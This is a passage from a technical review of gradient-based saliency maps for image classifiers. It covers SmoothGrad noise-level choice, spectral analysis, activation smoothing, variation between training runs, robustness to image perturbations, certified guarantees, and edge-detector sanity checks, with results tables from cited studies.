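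| Noise level | SmoothGrad, slow pixel | SmoothGrad, fast pixel | SmoothGrad-Squared, slow pixel | SmoothGrad-Squared, fast pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 1.82 | 0.91 | 8.34 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 8.00 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.00001 | 0.52 | 8.00 |

SmoothGrad's ranking reverses at a noise level of about 7%. Each entry in the table is correct for its own noise level, but none can be called the pixel's importance on its own. SmoothGrad-Squared ranks the fast pixel first at every noise level in the table, although the published formula predicts otherwise.

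Trained networks show changes of this kind too. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour show SmoothGrad-Squared maps for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, that differ visibly between noise levels for the same photographs. They also show pixels whose signed SmoothGrad entry is positive at one noise level and negative at another. This can happen when a pixel has a slow wave that is rising at the image and a fast wave that is falling. The fast wave determines the sign until the noise suppresses it. A blue "evidence against" dot in a signed map can therefore turn into a red "evidence for" dot when only the noise level changes.

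The classifier's confidence can't be used to predict the problem. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the same researchers compared the unsmoothed squared-gradient map with the SmoothGrad-Squared maps across the range of noise levels. They found no clear correlation between how much the maps changed and how uncertain the classifier was about the image.

### A rule for choosing the noise level

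Smilkov and colleagues chose their noise levels by eye, which invites a user to adjust $\sigma$ until the map shows what the user expected. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour propose a rule that leaves less room for this. They choose the noise level at which the shape of the filter most resembles the classifier's own spectrum, measured by cosine similarity. Nobody can compute that spectrum directly for a deep network, but their formula turns the similarity into something a program can calculate:

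$$\text{similarity}(\sigma) \propto \sigma^{5/2} \times \text{(sum of the SmoothGrad-Squared map)}$$

The program computes a SmoothGrad-Squared map at each of several noise levels, adds up each map's entries, multiplies the sum by $\sigma^{5/2}$ and keeps the noise level with the largest result. It can choose a noise level for a whole dataset, one image or one pixel.

A network's spectrum changes with the overall scale of its input, so the program fades the image as it adds noise. It also limits the noise. A classifier should become less certain as Gaussian noise increases, but beyond some point ResNet-50 became more certain again on ImageNet photographs. The researchers set the limit just before that point, and suggest that inputs noisier than this lie too far outside the training data.

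They tested the rule with deletion scores on 10,000 ImageNet images. A deletion score measures how much of the classifier's output remains as pixels are removed, starting with those the map ranks highest. A lower score is better because it means that removing those pixels reduced the output more. For ResNet-50, the rule worsened the score from 0.157 at the usual 10% noise to 0.187. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, it improved the score from 0.209 to 0.170. The rule therefore does not reliably find the noise level that scores best on this test, and the test itself has weaknesses.

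The derivation has deeper problems. It uses the formula for SmoothGrad-Squared, so it assumes that noise suppresses high frequencies in a map of squares. But in the two-wave example, the sum of the map levels off at about 8.5 instead of falling towards zero. This sum multiplied by $\sigma^{5/2}$ grows without limit, so the rule would always give the highest noise level available. The exponent of 5/2 also comes from treating each pixel separately, although SmoothGrad adds noise to all of them at once. The researchers point out that "optimal" means extracting the most information about the classifier, whether or not a person would consider that information relevant.

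A fixed convention for choosing the noise level still stops people from tuning a map to their expectations, though always using 15% would do that too. A convention also makes maps comparable, but it cannot resolve a contradiction between maps made at different noise levels, because it only leaves the other maps out.

SpectralLens, the second proposal in *On Spectral Properties*, averages SmoothGrad-Squared maps over the whole range of noise levels. Its deletion scores were 0.169 for ResNet-50 and 0.149 for the vision transformer. A companion map, ArgLens, shows the noise level at which each pixel's value is largest. The two maps are best read together because the average alone doesn't show whether a bright pixel was bright at every noise level or only at one. Printing SmoothGrad maps at three or four noise levels side by side is simpler and gives much of the same benefit.

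### Smoothing the network's activation function

The filter analysis describes what SmoothGrad does to fine detail, but not why a network has so much of it. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* traces part of it to ReLU, whose output has a corner at zero. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues measure the speckle of a map by its expected frequency:

$$\text{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega$$

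In this formula, $\omega$ is a frequency across the picture, and $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's variation at that frequency. The expected frequency is low for a map made of broad blobs and high for one that alternates from pixel to pixel. Before the calculation, they replace the map's entries with values based on rank, so the absolute size of the derivatives doesn't affect the result.

A theorem connects this frequency across the map with the earlier frequencies along pixel values. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a step across the picture is also a small step in pixel value, and a sharp bend in the score can produce a sharp change between neighbouring entries of the map. The proof uses a simpler mathematical model in place of the network, with one training image and one image to be explained. It makes the link plausible for real networks, but most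 of the evidence has to come from the experiments.

For these, the researchers trained small convolutional networks with ReLU and with smoothed versions of it, using

$$\text{SoftPlus}(x;\beta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

A small $\beta$ gives a gentle bend where ReLU has its corner, and as $\beta$ grows the function approaches ReLU. The experiments used Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and, at two image sizes, Imagenette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). Within each dataset, the networks had the same architecture and training settings. Training stopped once a network reached a set accuracy on held-out images (80%, 70% and 60% for the three datasets respectively), so that the networks being compared would be about equally accurate. Across ten random starts per dataset, the expected frequency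 of the plain gradient rose on average with $\beta$ for all four combinations of dataset and image size.

Changing only the activation function changed how speckled the plain gradient was, so at least some of the speckle comes from the function the network computes. This does not show that the network needed the fine detail for its answers, since networks with more and less speckle ended at the same accuracy.

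Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales intermediate values during training, also generally increased the high-frequency part of the maps considerably, while network depth made little difference. Contrary to the theory, vision transformers trained on Imagenette had a slightly lower expected frequency with ReLU than with GELU, a smooth alternative (0.239 against 0.248, in the paper's units). Adding Gaussian noise to the training images had a negligible effect. Smilkov and colleagues had reported that such training cleaned up the maps, but they judged this by eye and on a different network.

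### The explanation gap

A smoothed network has a clean plain gradient that still describes the network itself. SmoothGrad leaves the network alone and describes the smoothed classifier instead. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues define the cost of this substitution, the explanation gap, as the squared distance between the gradients of the original function $f$ and its substitute $\tilde f$, summed over images:

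$$\mathcal{G}(f,\tilde f) = \int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla\tilde f(x)\|^2\, dx$$

For many methods, the substitute function is unknown, so the researchers use the absolute difference between the expected frequency of a method's map and that of the plain gradient as a proxy. The table lists these differences below a first row that gives the plain gradient's own expected frequency.

| | Small network on Imagenette, ReLU | Same design, smoothed ReLU ($\beta = 0.9$) | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Vision transformer on ImageNet |
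|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected frequency of the plain gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| Gap: SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Gap: Integrated Gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Gap: Guided Backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Gap: Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by about a quarter for the small ReLU network, by 6% for ResNet-50 and by less than 1% for the vision transformer. The smoothed network's maps had little high-frequency content for it to remove. A method's maps can also differ in expected frequency from the plain gradient because the method adds roughness. On ResNet-50, Guided Backpropagation produced maps with a higher expected frequency than the plain gradient.

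These numbers are a weak measure of faithfulness, because expected frequency depends on how finely a map varies and not on where its bright pixels are. If a plain-gradient map were shifted sideways by 50 pixels, with the edge wrapping round, every dot would be in the wrong place, but the expected frequency would stay the same and the gap would be zero. The tiny gaps for Integrated Gradients show the same weakness, because that method can mark quite different pixels from the plain gradient. This indirect measure is unnecessary for SmoothGrad, because its substitute function is known and a researcher could subtract the two maps and measure the distance directly. Ye and Farnia give an upper bound on this distance, the fidelity error.

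The definition also assumes that the speckle is information, which is the point in dispute. It takes the plain gradient as the truth, so the plain gradient always has a gap of zero and any method that removes speckle counts as less faithful. Someone who thinks the fluctuations are meaningless would reject that standard, and could cite saturation as a case where the plain gradient itself is misleading.

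### Training a smoother classifier

The smoothed ReLU networks suggest that changing the classifier could remove the need to clean its plain gradient. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi pursue this idea in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), mainly through adversarial training. For each training image, a program searches for the small change to the pixels that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered image. They also add feature-map smoothing. After the network's first block of layers, a small Gaussian blur smooths each grid of intermediate results, and the network adds a learned mixture of the blurred grids to the originals.

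They give a mathematical reason to expect steadier maps. In a single-layer network, the plain gradient changes between two nearby images by at most the distance between the images, multiplied by the squared size of the weights and the greatest curvature of the activation function. Less curvature therefore means steadier gradients. The bound needs a smooth activation function, so it does not cover ReLU networks, but it explains the choice of methods.

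For each of three datasets, Bhusal and colleagues trained an ordinary network, an adversarially trained network and a network with both changes. Sparsity in the table is the Gini index of the plain-gradient map, which is near 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all the importance. Output instability is the largest relative change in the map per unit of change in the class scores, among nearby images that the network assigns to the same class, so lower is better.

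| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Sparsity, Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Sparsity, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Sparsity, Imagenette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Output instability, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
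| Output instability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Output instability, Imagenette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only slightly sparser on Imagenette. It also made them less stable relative to the output. Adding a Gaussian blur recovered only part of the lost stability, so the maps were still less stable than the ordinary network's on all three datasets. With a median filter instead of the Gaussian blur, they were more stable than the ordinary network's on Fashion-MNIST (10.01) and Imagenette (2.55), but not on CIFAR-10.

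On Imagenette, the network with both changes makes about nine times as many errors as the ordinary one. Someone who is free to choose which classifier to deploy may accept that loss of accuracy in return for robustness and cleaner maps. Retraining doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision that an existing classifier has already made, because the retrained network is a different classifier and its maps don't explain the original's decisions. The study tested only the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, so it does not show whether smoothing the model gives better maps than applying SmoothGrad to the original.

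The researchers recruited 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each student viewed 60 plain-gradient maps, made from 20 Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and the three kinds of network, without knowing which network a map came from. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

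| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

These ratings measure plausibility. The students did not have to predict what a network would do or find its mistakes, so the ratings cannot show that anyone understood a network better. On both datasets, the students gave the ordinary network's maps the lowest trust scores, even though that network makes about half as many errors as the other two.

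### How much the fluctuations matter to the answer

The best argument that the speckle is meaningless is that a steep gradient can come from a tiny change in the score. A ripple with an amplitude of 0.01 can change the score by at most 0.02, however steep it is. If the winning class leads by several points, that ripple doesn't affect the answer, even though it may dominate the map. This is consistent with the original demonstration by Smilkov and colleagues, in which the derivatives swung but the network's answer never changed.

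The argument depends on the size of the lead. When two classes are nearly tied, a low ripple can decide between them, as it did in the two-pixel example. Many small effects can also add up across an image. Bhusal and colleagues attacked their networks with the kind of worst-case changes they used in adversarial training, which were limited on Imagenette to one brightness step out of 255 per pixel value. These changes, too small to see, cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 96.3% to 1.6%. But the drop doesn't require steep ripples, because changing all 150,528 pixel values in the right directions would have the same effect even if every slope were gentle. The attack shows that the network is sensitive to tiny changes, but it doesn't show that the brightest dots in its plain-gradient map are the important ones.

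When Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues removed the accuracy limit and trained their Imagenette networks until they stopped improving, the smoother networks ended with lower accuracy. They attribute this to preventing the networks from learning high-frequency information, which would mean that some of the fine detail was useful. But they also note that standard weight initialization suits ReLU better than its smoothed versions, so the smoother networks may have trained less well for that reason. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy, but it changes far more about a network than its use of fine detail.

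The evidence therefore does not show that SmoothGrad always removes noise or always removes information, but a partial check is possible for a particular image. SmoothGrad already runs each noisy copy through the network, so averaging the class scores to get the smoothed classifier's output takes little extra computation. If the same class wins by a similar margin, the broad trends are enough to produce the original answer without the fluctuations. If another class wins, the map describes a classifier that gives a different answer from the original, and either SmoothGrad has removed something that mattered or the noise has spoiled the image. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two classifiers can give the same answer using different pixels.

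## How much does the map change between training runs and after tiny image changes?

Ordinary training may well produce pairs of classifiers that give the same answers using different pixels. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so running the same program twice gives two different networks, usually with about the same accuracy. If their saliency maps differ, each map may still correctly describe its own network, but neither can be assumed to show what makes a golf ball recognisable in general.

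### Networks that differ only by chance

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained groups of 30 networks with the same design, training images and settings but different random starts. They used three convolutional designs (VGG19, ResNet-18 and ResNet-101) and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. One group of ResNet-18 networks ended with accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each test image, they made a map from every network in the group and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of each entry. Their signal-to-noise ratio compares the two:

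$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|s\|}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a map, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. At a ratio of 1, the part the maps share is as large as the part that varies. The cosine similarity between two networks' maps is roughly $\text{SNR}^2/(1+\text{SNR}^2)$, which is one half when the ratio is 1. Thirty maps with nothing in common would still have a ratio of about 0.18, because the average of 30 random maps is not exactly zero.

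The table also includes LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the score among the pixels.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | CIFAR-10: VGG19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | Imagenette: VGG19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
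| Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM, late layer | 0.82 | 1.59 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |
| LIME | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

SmoothGrad's ratio is below 1 throughout the table. For ResNet-18 on Imagenette, the ratio is 0.68, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between two networks' maps. Woerl and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients rather than to the plain gradient, so the fair comparison is with the Integrated Gradients row above. Compared with that row, smoothing helped somewhat on CIFAR-10 and not at all on Imagenette. Small differences between the two rows mean little because the SmoothGrad figures come from 50 images per dataset.

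Grad-CAM's lead is partly due to the measure, because its maps contain no negative values and so cannot cancel when averaged. Even unrelated maps filled with random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 1.7. But a measure of visual similarity ranked the methods in much the same order on four images, so the lead is probably not due only to the choice of measure.

When Woerl and colleagues gave a group of ResNet-18 networks identical starting weights, the plain gradient's ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of the training images was enough to produce much of the variation between training runs. In separate tests on Fashion-MNIST, wider networks had steadier gradients, while depth and ReLUs made them less steady.

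The maps may be accurate despite these differences. Woerl and colleagues looked through the maps of many networks and had the impression that the networks concentrated on different features of the same class, with some background noise added. For a photograph of a golf ball, the plain gradients of two hand-picked networks highlighted almost entirely different areas. Even if both maps are accurate, neither can be read as a fact about golf balls.

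One remedy is to average the maps of many networks. Averaging over 30 networks raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 5.5, roughly the square root of 30. The averaged map shows what such networks tend to respond to, but it no longer explains any single network.

How much the maps vary depends on the task and the method. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compared networks that predict human judgments of an image's authenticity. Across ten random seeds per architecture, LIME maps had an average correlation of about 0.85, and Grad-CAM maps were also very consistent. Statistics calculated from many maps can be steadier than the individual maps, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found for its own correlation measures.

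### The trade-off between stability and fidelity

Ye and Farnia ask what SmoothGrad's noise does to this variation. They define stability by imagining two training sets that differ in a single image. A network trained on either set gives a map at some distance from the typical map, the average over all possible training sets. The stability error is the largest expected difference between these two distances, over every such pair of training sets and every image. They prove an upper bound on it that depends on the noise level as

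$$\text{stability bound} \propto \left(\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta c}}$$

Here $c$ sets the size of the training steps, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the training loss can change as the weights change. Ye and Farnia summarise the result as an improvement by a factor of $1/\sigma$, but that is accurate only when $\beta c$ is close to zero. Doubling the noise lowers the bound by 29% if $\beta c$ is 1, but by only 7% if it is 9. Their estimate of $\beta$ grows steeply with the depth of the network and the size of its weights, so for a deep network the bound may hardly depend on the noise.

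A simpler inequality explains why noise should help. It follows from the covariance formula for SmoothGrad, by the same steps that Ye and Farnia use in their appendix. For two networks with class scores $S$ and $S'$,

$$\|\text{SmoothGrad}_S(x) - \text{SmoothGrad}_{S'}(x)\| \le \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(S(x+z) - S'(x+z))^2\right]}$$

Networks that give similar scores to the noisy copies must therefore have similar SmoothGrad maps. Suppose one network has the two-pixel classifier's ripple and the other does not. Their scores never differ by more than 0.02, so at a noise level of 0.1 their SmoothGrad maps differ by at most 0.2, while their plain gradients can differ by 4.

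Noise has the opposite effect on the fidelity error, whose bound grows in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{m}$ for an image with $m$ pixel values. Doubling the noise doubles the bound, and so does doubling both the width and height of the image. The constant in the bound limits how much the gradient can change per unit of distance, so the argument works only if the gradient changes gradually. In a ReLU network, an image can lie so close to a border between linear regions that even tiny noise mixes the gradients from both sides. The fidelity error then does not shrink to zero as $\sigma$ does.

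Ye and Farnia also measured the trade-off in real maps, since upper bounds alone cannot show that it occurs. They drew two non-overlapping sets of 500,000 images from ImageNet's training data and trained a ResNet-50 on each. As the noise level rose, the two networks' maps became more similar, but each smoothed map moved further from its unsmoothed version. Smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

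The falling distance is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because averaging also shrinks the entries of a map. If every entry in both maps halves, the distance between them halves too, even though the maps agree no better. Ye and Farnia also used two measures that are less affected by this shrinkage. SSIM compares the local visual structure of two maps and equals 1 when they are identical. Top-pixel overlap is the number of pixels in the top 500 of both maps, divided by the number in the top 500 of either. The results below are averages over 512 test images, with 15% noise and 100 noisy copies of each image. Swin-T is a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-T is a recent convolutional network.

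| Networks compared | SSIM, plain gradient | SSIM, SmoothGrad | Overlap, plain gradient | Overlap, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s, separate training images | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Two ResNet-50s, different training recipes | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 | 0.141 | 0.180 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
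| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

Smoothing doubled the overlap in the first row, but it remained low. A value of 0.122 means that the two networks' SmoothGrad maps share about 109 of their 500 top pixels (22%), compared with about 57 for the plain gradient and about 5 for pixels chosen at random.

Ye and Farnia argue that how much noise to accept depends on what the map is for. Someone debugging a network wants to know why that network misread a particular scan. If another training run would have produced a different map, that is useful to know, because the fault may lie in this run. Debugging therefore calls for high fidelity and little smoothing. A researcher who uses a classifier to learn about the data, such as which regions of a retinal photograph are related to anaemia, needs stability because the results should survive retraining.

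The distinction is sound, although "fidelity" here means only closeness to the plain gradient. Averaging over networks is a more direct way to learn about the data, because it keeps what the networks have in common. Averaging over pixel noise keeps the broad trends of one network, whether or not other networks share them.

### Tiny changes to the image

Maps can also change while the network stays the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for image changes that a person would not notice and that altered the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the highlighted area moved to a cloud above it. When they instead randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the maps for the original and altered images shared on average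 fewer than 30% of their 1,000 top pixels, though their overall shape stayed largely intact.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's intermediate values with those for a reference image. They did not test SmoothGrad, so their numbers do not apply to it. They also point out that the plain gradient correctly measured the network's sensitivity at both images, and that its maps differed because the sensitivity had changed.

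SmoothGrad has a mathematical advantage here. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists Lipschitz stability among the properties an attribution method might have. It means that the map changes by at most some fixed multiple of the change in the image. The plain gradient of a ReLU network cannot have this property wherever it jumps at a border, but SmoothGrad can:

$$\|\text{SmoothGrad}(x) - \text{SmoothGrad}(x')\| \le \frac{G}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|$$

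where $G$ is the greatest length of the plain gradient. Ye and Farnia's appendix contains this bound. Agarwal and colleagues give a version with $G/(2\sigma)$, which is too small. For the one-pixel score $S(x) = |x|$, the gradient never exceeds 1 in size, but the SmoothGrad entry changes at a rate of about $0.8/\sigma$ at $x = 0$. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, prove another version for scores with a finite maximum, which improves with the square of the noise level.

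The first bound does not depend on the number of pixels, but it is useful only for very small changes. Two maps of length at most $G$ are never more than $2G$ apart, so the bound adds nothing once the image has moved by $2\sigma$, which is 0.2 at a noise level of 0.1. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by one brightness step moves the image by 1.5, and the random changes of 8 steps move it by 12. Only experiments can show whether SmoothGrad is steadier under changes this large.

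Wang and colleagues attacked maps for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of flower photographs with changes of up to 16 brightness steps. By most of their measures, SmoothGrad maps changed less than plain gradient and Integrated Gradients maps. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) also found SmoothGrad substantially more robust than unsmoothed maps, though not immune, and warned that an attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly.

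Making a classifier's answers robust does not necessarily protect its maps. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made plain-gradient maps steadier under random noise. But when Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) deliberately attacked the maps of a small MNIST network in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, the top quarter of pixels before and after the attack overlapped by 58.5% with adversarial training and 57.3% without it.

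### A shift that changes nothing

A map can also depend on how a program encodes an image. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, took a network trained on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and made a second version for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. They adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate for the shift, so the two networks gave the same output for every digit.

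The plain gradient is also the same in both encodings, but the gradient multiplied by the input is not. If a pixel has weight $w$ and value 0.2, its entry is $0.2w$ in the first encoding and $-0.8w$ in the second, although the decision is the same. Integrated Gradients gives the same map in both encodings if its baseline is a black image, but not if the baseline is all zeros. If the second encoding instead adds a pattern, such as a checkered box, to every image, the maps differ with either baseline.

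Kindermans and colleagues show that SmoothGrad behaves like whatever map it averages. Ordinary SmoothGrad averages plain gradients, so it passes the test, while SmoothGrad applied to gradient times input fails. One possible exception in practice is a patterned shift, which, unlike a constant one, can widen an image's pixel range. A program that sets the noise as a percentage of that range would then add more noise and produce a different map.

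### What a guarantee covers

Experiments with known attacks cannot rule out a better one. Levine and colleagues instead certify how many of a map's $K$ top entries must stay in the top $K$ after any change that moves the image by at most a distance $\rho$.

Their proof needs a map whose entries lie between 0 and 1 before averaging. Averaging over Gaussian noise then limits how quickly each entry can change. Let $\Phi$ be the function that gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a value. If an entry now equals $h$, it will stay above every entry that is now at or below

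$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(h) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right)$$

The factor of 2 allows for one entry falling while another rises. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.03$, an entry of 0.90 is certain to stay above every entry now at or below 0.75. At least 80 of the top 100 entries are certain to remain there if the 80th largest entry exceeds the 120th by the required margin.

The theorem does not apply to ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages signed gradients with no fixed range. Levine and colleagues therefore took the absolute values of each noisy copy's gradient and scaled them so that the largest equalled 1. The bounds were still useless at the usual 50 copies. The sampling error for an ImageNet image could reach 0.395 in either direction, so two entries had to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 1. Using 8,192 copies cut the required gap to about 0.06, but the guarantees remained unsatisfactory.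 For the squared version, the largest certified share of the top entries was 0.00023.

The scaling is probably the cause. A few extreme derivatives set the top of the scale and push almost all the other entries towards zero, so close together that their order can't be certified. Levine and colleagues found that capping the largest 1% of entries and setting the small ones to zero was enough to give useful guarantees.

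The main solution, Sparsified SmoothGrad, replaces the gradient sizes with ones and zeros. In each noisy copy, a fixed share of entries, such as the tenth with the largest gradients, get a 1 and the rest get a 0. Each entry's average is then the fraction of noisy copies in which it was in the top tenth. This spreads the values out, and the resulting guarantees for ImageNet images were non-vacuous.

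These guarantees cover only very small changes. The ImageNet tests used $\rho = 0.03$, equivalent to changing 58 of the 150,528 pixel values by one brightness step each. Ghorbani and colleagues' random changes were about 400 times larger. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) later replaced Gaussian noise with noise drawn uniformly from a ball. It guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the maps rather than a minimum overlap.

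A certificate gives only a lower limit on how much of a map survives a change to the image, so a map without one may still be robust. When Levine and colleagues attacked the maps of a CIFAR-10 network, a slightly relaxed Sparsified SmoothGrad was more robust than ordinary SmoothGrad. The squared version of SmoothGrad was about as robust as the relaxed one, despite having almost no certified robustness.

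### Why stability is not faithfulness

A program that returned the same picture for every image and every network would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. SmoothGrad comes close to this in the two-pixel example, where a noise level of 0.1 makes its map practically the same for every image. Attacks cannot change the map, and SmoothGrad would produce the same one for a retrained network with its ripple in a different place, even though the ripple can decide the class.

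Stability can be a flaw in a saliency map. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) argues that a method should give robust scores only where the classifier is robust. If a tiny change to the image alters what the classifier responds to, a faithful map must change too.

Some smoothing can still improve faithfulness. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measures infidelity, or how badly a map predicts the change in the score when the image is altered, and proves that smoothing reduces it under certain assumptions. On MNIST, the maps grew steadier as smoothing increased, but infidelity first fell and then rose, so the steadiest maps were not the most faithful. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of such measures, also notes that averaging over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness.

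Two networks' maps may also agree because both networks received the same image. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease classifiers, SmoothGrad maps still had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the weights of the final classifying layer were randomized. Some of that stability may come from the edges and textures of the photograph rather than from anything the classifier learned about disease.

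## Why can a map that looks right be wrong?

If the photograph itself supplies some of a map's structure, a convincing map is weaker evidence about the classifier than it seems. People usually reason that if the bright pixels trace a bird, the classifier must have recognised the bird by looking at it. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) makes a similar inference about a small network that correctly classified a handwritten 4. The saliency map was bright along the digit's stem and crossbar, which the paper takes as confirmation that the network bases its decisions on the right parts of the digit.

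An outline of the bird supports the inference only if a classifier that ignored the bird would probably have produced a different map. Suppose someone puts the chance that a classifier relies on the bird at 70% before seeing any map. Suppose also that the map traces the bird 95% of the time when the classifier relies on it, and 80% of the time when it doesn't. Seeing the outline then raises the chance to

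$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 73\%$$

which is hardly more than before. If the 80% were 10%, the same outline would raise the chance to 96%. These percentages are made up, but there are good reasons to think that the real counterpart of the 80% is often high.

### Edges without a classifier

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It has no classes and learns nothing from data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared its output with saliency maps of Inception v3 for three photographs, and the maps from some methods looked strikingly similar to it. Those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar, and they also barely changed when the researchers randomized the network's weights. The researchers also multiplied a photograph by its edge map, which blacks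 out everything except the edges, and the result looked much like the Guided Backpropagation map.

A saliency map that resembles an edge detector's output isn't necessarily wrong. A network that tells birds apart by their outlines ought to get a map of outlines. But an edge detector draws the bird whichever classifier is in use, even one that decides by the branch the bird sits on, so the bird's shape in a map can't show whether the classifier relies on the outline or the branch. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) add in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that edges catch people's attention. Gradient methods emphasise edges, so their maps tend to match what people expect whether or not they reflect anything about the model.

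A map made without a classifier can also serve as a baseline. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, asked whether the maps of breast-cancer classifiers mark tumours less well in dense tissue, which looks white on an X-ray, as many tumours do. Across 1,345 X-ray images of cancers, Grad-CAM maps marked the tumour more strongly than the background, but the difference was 0.86 bits smaller in dense breasts (each bit is a factor of two). A simple filter that marks small bright spots without a classifier had a gap of 0.44 bits, so a gap about half as large appears just because the tumours stand out less. Jaheen tested three methods, and only occlusion had a gap significantly larger than the filter's after correction for the number of tests. Occlusion blurs one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score drops.

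### How an untrained network can draw an edge

Adebayo and colleagues traced the effect to its source in a network with a single convolutional layer. A filter, a 3 by 3 grid of weights $w$, slides over a grey image. At each position the network takes a weighted sum $z$ of the pixel there and its eight neighbours and passes it through a ReLU. The score adds up the results:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i,j} \text{ReLU}(z_{ij}), \qquad z_{ij} = \sum_{k,l=-1}^{1} w_{kl}\, x_{i-k,\,j-l}$$

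(Most software leaves out the minus signs, which only flips the filter.) The pixel $x_{ij}$ enters nine of these sums, and it enters the one at position $(i+k,\, j+l)$ with weight $w_{kl}$. Let $a$ be 1 for a ReLU that is on, meaning that its input is positive, and 0 for one that is off. The derivative of the score is then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

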